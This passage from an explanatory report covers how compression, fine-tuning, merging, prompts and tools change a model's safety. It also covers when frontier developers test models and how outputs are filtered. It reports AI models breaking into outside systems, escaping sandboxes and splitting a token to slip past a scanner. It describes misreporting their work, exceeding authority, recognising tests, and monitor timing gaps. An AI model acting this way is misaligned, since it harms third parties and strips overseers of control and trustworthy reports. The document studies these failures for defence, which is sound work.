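To find the cause, Kaya added artificial errors to the original weights. Random errors of the same size as the real rounding errors moved compliance by up to several points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero. When Kaya reversed the sign of every real error, the estimated effect also reversed. The shift therefore seems to depend on the exact pattern of rounding errors, which differs between two programs that both produce a 4-bit model.

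Differences in rounding may help explain why results for the same model conflict. The refusal rate of the AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B fell by 22.73 points in Kadadekar's audit, while Kaya's AWQ version complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original model. The two studies also used different prompts and judges, so rounding may account for only part of the gap. The contrast is sharper for Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 61.82 points under AWQ. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports that the model's refusals of 520 harmful requests fell by only 0.4 points when it was stored in NF4, another 4-bit format. A test report should therefore name the exact file tested, because "tested at 4 bits" is too vague.

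Abbas and colleagues tested eight models, all with fewer than two billion weights. Quantizing the models to 4 bits lowered their refusal rate for harmful requests by 3.6 percentage points on average and raised the rate of harmful answers by 2.6 points. The effect varied widely between models. SmolLM2 1.7B's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 18.5 points, while two models' rates rose slightly. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 22.4 points in one Qwen model and fell by 15.2 in another. At 8 bits, the models refused harmful requests slightly more often on average than before quantization.

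Part of any measured change can come from the measuring tool. Many studies count a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I can't", so they can record a loss of safety that did not happen if quantization changes how a model words its refusals. Abbas and colleagues found that their first phrase list missed every refusal that one family of models wrote with a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. Even a corrected list showed a fall of 4.7 points, compared with the 3.6 they estimated with the help of human labels.

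Measurements taken inside the model have not replaced tests of its replies. Kadadekar tried four, and none could reliably pick out the dangerous versions. Prosvirnin and colleagues measured which words a model is disposed to use just before it replies, and how well these separate harmful requests from harmless ones. By their combined measure, three Qwen models lost some of their safety margin when quantized to 4 bits, although all three refused more often. This loss could be an early warning or mean nothing in practice. They state that passing their screen is "not a safety certification".

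### How to compare two versions

A firm can send the same requests to the original and the quantized model and count the refusals lost and gained. Counting only lost refusals is misleading, because some verdicts change even when nothing important has. In Kaya's second test, an 8-bit version changed the verdict on 3.0% to 10.1% of requests, depending on the model, with no clear effect on the overall rate. The 8-bit replies that Abbas and colleagues collected from SmolLM2 1.7B depended on which other requests the computer processed at the same time. When they shuffled the order of the requests, only 4% of the replies stayed identical, though the refusal rate barely changed.

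These random changes determine how many requests the test needs. If the verdict changes on a share *c* of *n* requests, and about as often in one direction as in the other, the 95% margin of error for the change in the refusal rate is roughly

1.96 × √(*c*/*n*)

If 10% of verdicts differ between the original model and the changed one, a test with 100 requests has a margin of error of about 6 points, and one with 400 has a margin of about 3. A firm that wants to notice a loss of 5 points therefore needs several hundred requests. It also needs harmless requests that sound dangerous, to detect whether the model has started to refuse too much.

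### Pruning

*Pruning* removes weights, or entire layers, that seem to contribute little to a model. The simplest method sets the smallest weights to zero. Developers normally decide what to remove based on how the model performs on ordinary tasks, so they may remove weights that matter mainly when someone makes a harmful request.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, tested both quantization and pruning on six models suited to phones, vehicles and other local devices. They sent each version 100 harmful requests and counted how many it answered that the original had refused. They also counted all changes between refusing and answering, in either direction. Subtracting the first count from the second gives the number of requests that the original answered but the altered version refused.

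| Model | 4-bit: refusals lost | 4-bit: refusals gained | 20% pruned: refusals lost | 20% pruned: refusals gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Li and colleagues conclude from the lost refusals that compression systematically weakens a model's safeguards, but their figures don't support this for the overall refusal rate. Across all six models, the 4-bit versions lost 34 refusals and gained 46, and the pruned versions lost 44 and gained 40. Most differences for individual models are within the margin of error for 100 requests.

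The gains may be partly false, because the researchers counted any reply containing a word such as "sorry", "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal. A model that gives full instructions and adds a warning would pass as safe. The losses could also include errors.

The study shows that the requests a model refused before pruning are not a reliable guide to what it will refuse afterward. Pruning a fifth of the weights changed the verdict on 6 to 24 of the 100 requests. A test at one level of pruning also can't replace a test at another. Qwen2.5 7B lost two refusals when the researchers removed 10% of its weights and seven at 20%, although numbers this small could differ by chance.

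### Fine-tuning on harmless data

A developer's safety training is itself a form of fine-tuning, so later training can weaken it, even without malicious examples. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models refused less after training on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. It reports that training on harmless recordings caused the same kind of loss in models that take sound as input. The vulnerability depended on the design of the component that converts sound into a form the language model can use.

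*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several reasons researchers have proposed for why later changes to a model can undo its safety training. Safety training may mostly affect the first few tokens of a reply and a small part of the weights, so a modest change could undo it. A model may also tend to return to what it learned in pretraining, which involved far more data than safety training did.

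*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an experiment to separate the effect of new data from that of the training procedure. The researchers used the same procedure to fine-tune models on Dolly, a public collection of instructions, and on data the models had generated themselves. The self-generated data made the models slightly safer at first and slightly less safe after more training, but Dolly reduced safety much more. The content or format of the new examples therefore seems to cause most of the loss of safety.

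The researchers ran each training job five times with different random starting conditions, because the results of one run do not reliably predict the results of the next. The firm in the running example should therefore test the model from every training run, even when it repeats a run with the same support conversations.

Fine-tuning can also affect a model's behaviour well outside the subject of the data. The audio paper cites work in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, led to misbehaviour on unrelated subjects in up to half of cases. If the firm also fine-tuned its model on old patches with security holes, it would need to test more than the new patches. Fine-tuning can also bring back knowledge that the developer had filtered out of the training data, so a test showing that the model lacks dangerous knowledge has to be repeated.

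An adapter has the same effects, even though it leaves the original weights and their signature unchanged. A behaviour test covers only one combination of model and adapter. If the firm keeps one adapter for customer support and another for patches, it has to test the model with each, and with both if it loads them together. Li and colleagues warn that a series of small adapter updates can gradually change what a model refuses while its performance on ordinary tasks stays steady. The firm should therefore compare each update with the version that last passed a full test, since a comparison with the previous update could miss a slow decline.

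### Merging with another model

*Merging* combines the weights of two or more models without further training. The simplest method averages the weights. Developers usually merge models they fine-tuned from the same base, for example to combine one model's skill in French with another's in mathematics.

Suppose safety training raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.58 in the first model, while the second model still has 0.50. Averaging the two models' weights gives 0.54, which keeps half of the change. The merged model will not necessarily refuse half as often, because a refusal depends on many weights together. It may refuse nearly everything that the first model refused, or very little of it. Merging two models that each passed a safety test can also produce behaviour that neither had.

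The safety results for the original models are therefore only a guide to what the firm should look for. The merged file is a new model and needs the full set of behaviour tests. The firm also needs to know the history of both original models, since a backdoor in either may survive the merge.

Models can be built to pass safety tests but misbehave once somebody quantizes, prunes or merges them. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) tested 156 configurations in *All-in-One*, and 137 of them misbehaved in this way at a rate of at least 20%. A firm that downloads a model with an excellent test report therefore still has to test the version it will run.

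### New instructions, settings and tools

Some changes leave the model file untouched. An operator normally puts a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions, in front of every conversation. It might tell the model to answer only questions about the operator's products. If somebody rewrites the prompt to make the model more helpful, the weights stay the same and the file's hash and signature stay valid, but the operator has tested the model only with the old prompt.

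Kaya's experiments suggest how much a few words can matter. The 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B complied with jailbreaks 10.3 points less often than the original. When every reply had to start with "Sure, here is", the difference shrank to 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Those words were in the reply, not the system prompt, so this is only indirect evidence about system prompts. Kaya also had to hold constant the date in Llama's standard prompt format to keep the test runs comparable.

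Changing the settings for running a model can have a similar effect. *Temperature* controls how random the choice of each token is. *Q-resafe* (2025) gives an example in which lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 turned a refusal into a harmful answer. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, raising it from 0 to 0.7 made models based on Llama more harmful on average and had no visible effect on those based on Mistral. So neither high nor low temperature is safer in general, and the firm should test at the temperature that customers will get.

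Operators can also save memory by using fewer bits to store the *KV cache*, the intermediate results a model keeps while it works on a conversation. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examines this with 1,894 prompts. It checks each prompt for a change from refusal to compliance, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Results here also depend on how refusals are measured. Abbas and colleagues cite an experiment with a compressed cache in which a keyword count showed fewer refusals but an AI classifier did not.

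Giving a model a new tool changes what its output can do. Suppose the firm lets its support model issue refunds. If the model invents a refund policy, it now issues a payment instead of just making a false promise that an employee could correct. Tests in which the model only writes text can't show whether it pays the right person the right amount, or whether a customer can talk it into paying twice.

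Tools also bring new text into the conversation. A search tool can supply dangerous knowledge that the model lacks, and a web page or an email may contain instructions aimed at the model. A test of the model without the tool covers neither case. The firm should run the new test with dummy accounts, so that a mistake does no harm.

Changes can also interact. Li and colleagues cite evaluations in which quantization made models worse at using tools even though their general abilities stayed fairly stable. A firm that quantizes a model after adding the refund tool should therefore repeat the refund tests on the quantized model.

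### Which tests to repeat

The table assumes that the firm has a full set of results for the version before the change.

| Change | Results that no longer hold | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| File format only | File scan, signature | Scan and sign the new file, compare the weights, run a short behaviour test |
| Quantization | Refusals, unnecessary refusals, quality, use of tools | Compare with the original on several hundred harmful and harmless requests; repeat the quality and tool tests |
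| Pruning | The same, for that level of pruning | The same, for every level the firm wants to use |
| Fine-tuning or a new adapter | All behaviour results, including missing knowledge | Full behaviour test of the exact model and adapter |
| Merging | All behaviour results for both models | Full behaviour test of the merged model |
| New system prompt | Refusals, unnecessary refusals, keeping to instructions | The same requests with the new prompt, including attempts to get around it |
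| New temperature or cache setting | Refusals and quality at the old setting | Short comparison at the new setting |
| New tool | Any result that assumed the model could only write text or lacked certain information | Tasks with the tool and dummy accounts, including hostile text in what the tool returns |

Quantization, pruning, fine-tuning and merging also produce a new file, which needs a new scan and signature. A new prompt, setting or tool doesn't change the model's hash, so a checkpoint that compares only the hash will let the change through. The firm can avoid this by listing the prompt, settings and tools in a signed record with the model's hash, and asking for a new test result whenever any entry changes.

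The cost of repeating tests after every change is a bigger obstacle for tests that need experts, who may spend weeks trying to make a model misbehave, than for automated comparisons. Kadadekar used about 50 hours of computing on graphics processors to generate and grade the safety answers for all 51 versions, or roughly one hour per version. The rented processor for the larger models cost $0.77 an hour. For a model of the size in the running example, the computing for an automated retest therefore costs less than a few minutes of an employee's time. Retests cost more for larger models and for long tasks with tools.

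Li and colleagues recommend measuring safety after each change and then accepting, adjusting or reversing it. A firm can do this with the automated comparison and keep the expensive tests for the final version. If it skips these comparisons and the final version fails, it has to work backwards to find which change was responsible. It should also decide beforehand how large a drop in safety will trigger a full test, because after weeks of work on a new version it will be tempted to call any drop acceptable.

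The firm can also save money by quantizing the model before the experts start testing. They then test the version that customers will use, and the firm pays them only once.

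## When to test a model's behaviour: in training, before internal use, before release

A firm that fine-tunes a small model can leave its main behaviour test until the model is finished, since an unfinished model does nothing until someone loads it. Companies that build the most capable models, often called *frontier models*, can't wait that long. Their models run code and use software tools during training, and employees use a new model before customers do. A test just before release can't prevent harm at either stage.

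OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In research, the model stays in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts what it can reach. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment, customers do. A model has to pass a safety review to enter the next stage. Developers can test its behaviour at four points: before a training run and on snapshots during it, both within the research stage, and at the reviews before internal and external deployment.

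| When to test | Harm the test can still prevent | What it can't show yet | What a delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a training run starts or continues | Damage the model does during training | How the run will change the model | Idle computers and a later model |
| On snapshots during training | Damage in the rest of the run; finishing a faulty model | The effect of the remaining training | Idle computers, if training stops for the test |
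| Before internal use | Leaks and damage by a model with employees' access | Faults that appear only in long, real work | Employees wait for a better tool |
| Before release | Misuse by customers; damage to their systems | Uses that no tester thought of | Lost sales and ground lost to competitors |

### Before a training run starts or continues

Much of the danger in training comes from *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and training makes the behaviour that scores well more likely. Such tasks require the model to run code, which a capable model may use to attack other systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test (covered in a later section).

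OpenAI then paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back its largest planned run for longer while it trained and tested at a smaller scale and isolated its research computers more strongly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, after the company introduced new security requirements.

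Before a training run, there is no trained model to test, so checks have to examine what goes into the run, including the starting model, the tasks, the programs that score them, the sandbox and the monitoring. A badly written task can teach a model to cheat, for example if the model can earn a full score by editing the scoring program. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's advice to have both AI agents and people review the tasks. OpenAI also suggests using snapshots from frontier training runs to attack the sandbox, so that its staff can find and fix the sandbox's weaknesses.

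The developer can set out the results in a *safety case*, a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants.

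The proposed procedure allows senior managers at OpenAI to block a training run. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese summary of the guidelines, explains that someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report, which looks for flaws in the safety case and estimates the risk independently. The training team has to answer it. Senior managers, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a problem that could invalidate the case is found later, such as a new security hole, the company has to start its plan for pausing every affected run. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

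A check before the run can still miss a flaw in the sandbox. On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a "Control Room", which can stop further output from a model in research within 35 seconds of a command. It works on the computers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch.

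### On snapshots while training goes on

A snapshot taken during training lets testers examine the model itself, but if training continues, the model will have changed by the time they finish. The developer has to decide how often to test and whether to pause training during the tests.

OpenAI's first safety framework tied the timing of tests to *effective compute*, which counts the computing used in training along with gains from better methods. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI would test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled. If a training run adds effective compute at a constant rate for 100 days and the first test is on day 1, the next tests fall on days 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The last two tests are 32 days apart, and training continues for 36 days after the last one.

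Another early commentary, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, preferred this schedule to Anthropic's, which allowed more training between tests. It cited research in which in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. In the 100-day run, that could happen between days 20 and 100. Testing at every doubling would catch the ability partly formed on day 32 or 64, but testing at every fivefold increase could fail to catch it until training was over. Scheduling tests by compute probably suits pretraining better than RL, in which a comparatively short period of training can change how a model acts.

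A bad result on a snapshot is more informative than a good one. If the half-trained model can already break into well-protected computers, the finished one probably can too, but a model that can't do so yet may learn to in the remaining weeks. Refusals are harder to predict, because the developer may not have started safety training yet, and later training can strengthen or weaken what the model has learned.

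Signs of a dangerous capability in an unfinished model can justify precautions before anyone confirms them. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It confirmed the level on 1 September, so waiting for confirmation would have left Astra under weaker monitoring for another 25 days.

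Whether to stop training during a test depends on the harm that the model could do in the meantime. Let *d* be the cost of leaving the computers idle during the test, *p* the probability that the snapshot fails, and *H* the average damage that a failing model would do if training continued. Stopping costs *d* every time. If training continues and the snapshot fails, the developer has to discard the work done since then and also bears the damage, so continuing costs *p*(*d* + *H*) on average. Stopping is cheaper if

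*H* > *d*(1 − *p*)/*p*

If one snapshot in 20 fails, stopping is worthwhile when the expected damage from a failing model exceeds 19 times the cost of the idle computers. A tendency to give rude answers does almost no damage in training, so the developer can keep training while it tests for that. It has a much stronger reason to stop while it tests whether the model may attack other companies' systems. Neither *p* nor *H* is easy to estimate, but the formula shows why one rule for all tests would be wasteful.

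The developer can also stop only the dangerous part of the work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused research tasks in which models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided task by task what could resume.

Between tests, the developer can monitor what the model does in training. OpenAI does this with a cascade like those described earlier. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert is of the most serious kind, employees then have 30 minutes to show that it is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

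Monitoring can't replace snapshot tests, because it shows only how the model behaves on its training tasks. A tester can put the snapshot in a situation that training doesn't include, such as an angry customer demanding a refund. An alert can also come too late, because a model has an hour to act if both 30-minute periods run out, and that was long enough for the escape in the next case.

### Before employees use the model

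Employees can give an internal model access to the internet and to the company's messages, code and computer systems. A faulty model can then leak or damage far more than it could in a sandbox. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where tests before internal use missed serious faults.

The model could work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI had announced in May 2026 that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group inside the company was using it under monitoring. It once worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses. But the model followed the contest's instructions, which are to submit results to GitHub,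 a public site for sharing code.

The sandbox was supposed to block such a submission. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one searched for about an hour, found a security hole and published its result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record entries cite it.

In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the server that ran the test. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the whole token never reached the scanner. It stated openly that it did this to get around the scanner. A check on each separate action could easily miss this, because each step may look acceptable on its own.

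OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions. It also built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can interrupt a session until the user has looked at it. OpenAI tested these safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, but OpenAI gives no figures, and the model doesn't always repeat its behaviour when a situation is recreated.

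OpenAI rated all the missed actions as low severity. In one, the model connected to other running machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach some belonging to other employees. In another, it ran a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on its machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out, so its low rating seems partly due to luck.

The company then restored limited access and by 20 July had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards for several weeks. It concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should begin with limited, monitored use. The case supports this, since monitoring found the faults while few people were using the model. The earlier tests also seem to have been too short. A tester who had let the model work for several hours in a more secure sandbox might have seen the same persistence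 before any employee got access.

For Astra, OpenAI introduced a mandatory test before broader internal use. It tested *alignment*, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. By November the company was requiring a safety review between all three stages. A test before internal use is useful only to the extent that it resembles the work employees will give the model, which may include tasks that last for days.

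### Before public release

A release exposes the model to people who want to misuse it, so the final tests have to cover both what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. Testers use a version with some safeguards switched off to measure how dangerous the model could be, and the version customers will receive to learn what an attacker could get from it.

OpenAI used several tests of this kind on Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the problems had been in Astra's training data, so it built a second version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

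OpenAI tested the safeguards with jailbreaks that ask for forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also runs separate filters on requests and answers, because the model does not refuse every jailbreak.

The attack on Hugging Face prompted a third test. Testers gave the models extremely hard or impossible tasks and left surrounding systems open to attack as bait. Sol tried to break into those systems in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra's result doesn't rule out an occasional failure, because the number of tests was limited, and the same applies to PickleBall's perfect score on 84 malicious files.

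A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem, called *eval awareness*, and combines fixed tests with monitoring, simulated deployment and attempts by auditors to provoke bad behaviour. The training guidelines from September recommend tracking how often a model recognises a test and setting a level at which the developer must stop.

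On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. By the end of the month, it had cancelled the release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers found safety problems in internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the new model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it exceeded its authority by acting without permission and sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

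OpenAI therefore caught the problem in tests before any customer had the model. It had already paid for the training, but it kept the *base model*, the version that RL training started from, and hopes to build later models on it. The loss was much easier to reverse than the leak in the NanoGPT case. But a test before release can't undo anything a model did earlier, so the outcome would have been worse if GPT-6.1 Astra had also broken out of a sandbox.

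OpenAI had made a particular effort to train Astra to stay within its authority, and Astra had done well at this. Its successor did worse at it within a month. A developer should therefore run the full set of tests on every new version, even one that looks like a small update.

### Who can stop the work, and what the law requires

OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, ties the timing of safeguards to what a model can do. The company doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For "Critical" capability, it must also reduce them sufficiently during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, recommends safeguards to the company's leaders, who decide under the oversight of a board committee.

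Other developers have similar arrangements. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, Anthropic's policy sent high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. Google DeepMind's internal safety and compliance councils reviewed the response when a model reached an alert threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older review of three developers' policies, found that all three set conditions for halting development and typically planned tests during training and before and after deployment.

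In each case the company judges its own work. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies of twelve developers, and seven received 0% on involving internal auditors. The policies also leave much to the developer's discretion, so it is hard for a regulator to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Giving the chief scientist a veto is useful, but the chief scientist works for the company that wants to release the model.

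California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed, a technology news site. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. A developer can therefore break the law by skipping a test it promised, but developers largely decide what to promise. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and calls for a report to the EU's AI Office before the model goes on the market. Neither law requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before release.

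OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released, but it covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The law therefore covers internal use less fully than release.

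Some duties continue after release. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do, or if connecting the model to other software raises the risk.

A court could also stop the work. Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until outsiders approve its safeguards, though Mowshowitz is unsure whether the case has merit. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

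### What outside testers receive, and when

Outside testers may notice faults that the developer's staff overlook. Developers had already used them to measure what models can do and to look for weaknesses in safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will also examine models during training and internal use. The organisations can receive snapshots, source code, training data and test results, depending on what each assessment needs.

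Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

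*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, gives Apollo's terms. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

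Critics consider this much less than the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

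A long study can also be too slow to affect a particular release. OpenAI planned GPT-6.1 Astra so soon after GPT-6 Astra that a four-month study begun at the release of GPT-6 Astra would have ended long after the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders who want to influence a release have to start during training or examine the process that produces every model. Even then, OpenAI's September guidelines give the vetoes to its own managers.

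### The dispute over early tests

The main reason to test early is that models can do harm before release. The NanoGPT escape and the September break through the internet restrictions both happened inside OpenAI, with no customer involved. Testing early can also save money, because a developer who finds a fault halfway through a training run doesn't have to pay for the second half. In Mowshowitz's post, the security researcher Sean Heelan says a company should run RL only if it can guarantee that its models won't interfere with other people's systems, and that the difficulty of guaranteeing this is the company's problem.

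However, early tests take time and computing, and the model will still change afterwards, so a good result can reassure people for longer than it should. The delays are large enough to matter. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security requirements alone. A company that slows down alone can also lose ground to competitors. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed that all developers show adequate safeguards at agreed levels of capability before they continue. The proposal doesn't settle where the first level should be or what would count as passing, so it can't yet stop any developer from continuing.

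A model will keep changing during training, so an early test result is a poor basis for approving a release. It is much more useful for deciding whether the current snapshot may keep running code, because that snapshot is the model that could do damage now. Early tests therefore only need to cover what the model could do with its current access, such as escaping from its sandbox, and tests of how it treats customers can wait. The developer has to test again whenever it gives the model more access, even if the weights have not changed.

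Early tests matter less for the firm in the running example. Its model only reads and writes text during fine-tuning, so a bad snapshot can't do much harm, and a failed run costs little to repeat. A quick comparison on a few snapshots is enough to avoid wasting the rest of the run. The firm has more to gain from a trial with its own employees. They can use the quantized model on old support requests for a week or two before it answers a customer. The firm should keep the refund tool connected to dummy accounts during the trial, since employees are likely to try things that the written tests left out.

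## Checks on generated text and code before use

Even a model tested carefully before launch will sometimes write a false answer or a faulty patch. A firm can catch these errors by checking each output before a person reads it, before a computer runs it, or before the firm stores it as training data.

| What happens next | What the firm can still undo | What it can't easily undo |
|---|---|---|
| A customer reads an answer | It can correct a false statement | The customer has seen the dangerous instructions or another person's address, and may have copied them |
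| A computer runs the code | It can reinstall the old version and restore files from a backup | The code has sent data or money to a stranger |
| A training program learns from the output | It can delete the output until training starts | Nobody can cut one example out of the finished weights, so the firm has to return to an earlier version and train again |

The same output may need a different check at each point. A command that deletes a folder is harmless to read but can do damage if someone runs it. A customer's address is harmless in a reply to that customer, but it shouldn't enter a training set, because a later model might repeat it to somebody else.

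### When to read the answer

Most closed models that companies offer over the internet come with filters for requests and answers. Developers who use open models have to find and install their own, as François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. The firm in the running example is in this position. Its filter would usually be a *classifier*, a model that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful. The firm has to decide what the classifier reads.

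| What the classifier reads | Delay | What it can take into account | Harm already shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | Very little | Only what the customer asked | None |
| The answer as the model writes it | From almost none to about a sentence | The request and the answer so far | None if the firm holds text back until it passes, otherwise a few words or sentences |
| The finished answer | The whole time the model takes to write | Everything | None if the firm holds the answer back, otherwise all of it |

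Checking the request saves computation, because the firm doesn't have to generate an answer that it will reject. The classifier in *PGuard* (2026) reuses calculations that the model makes while reading the request, so its result is ready before the model starts writing. But an innocent request can lead to a harmful answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a question about how poisonous a pesticide is, which the model answers properly for several paragraphs before explaining how to make the poison.

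A classifier that checks the finished answer has the full context, but the customer sees nothing until the whole answer is written. At 50 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes six seconds. If the firm checks and releases one sentence at a time, a 20-token first sentence appears after 0.4 seconds plus the time for the check.

Commercial products can finish checking text before showing it or show it while the checks run. By default, Amazon's filter scans each piece of text before releasing it, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Customers can instead have the text sent immediately and scanned in the background, but the filter then blocks only what comes after the first problem it finds. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends showing text before the checks finish only for low-risk uses where speed matters.

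An unfinished answer is harder to judge. If it begins by naming the first ingredient of a dangerous compound, it may turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a recipe. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, therefore check the text at the end of each sentence, while the model is already writing the next one. They measured how many harmful answers several classifiers had flagged after one, two and six sentences. These are results on WildGuardTest, a public test set:

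| Classifier | Flagged after 1 sentence | After 2 | After 6 | Harmless answers flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 83.5% | 88.7% | 94.4% | 4.5% |
| WildGuard | 65.5% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 33.8% | 52.8% | 67.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, without special training | 23.4% | 39.4% | 72.6% | 16.3% |

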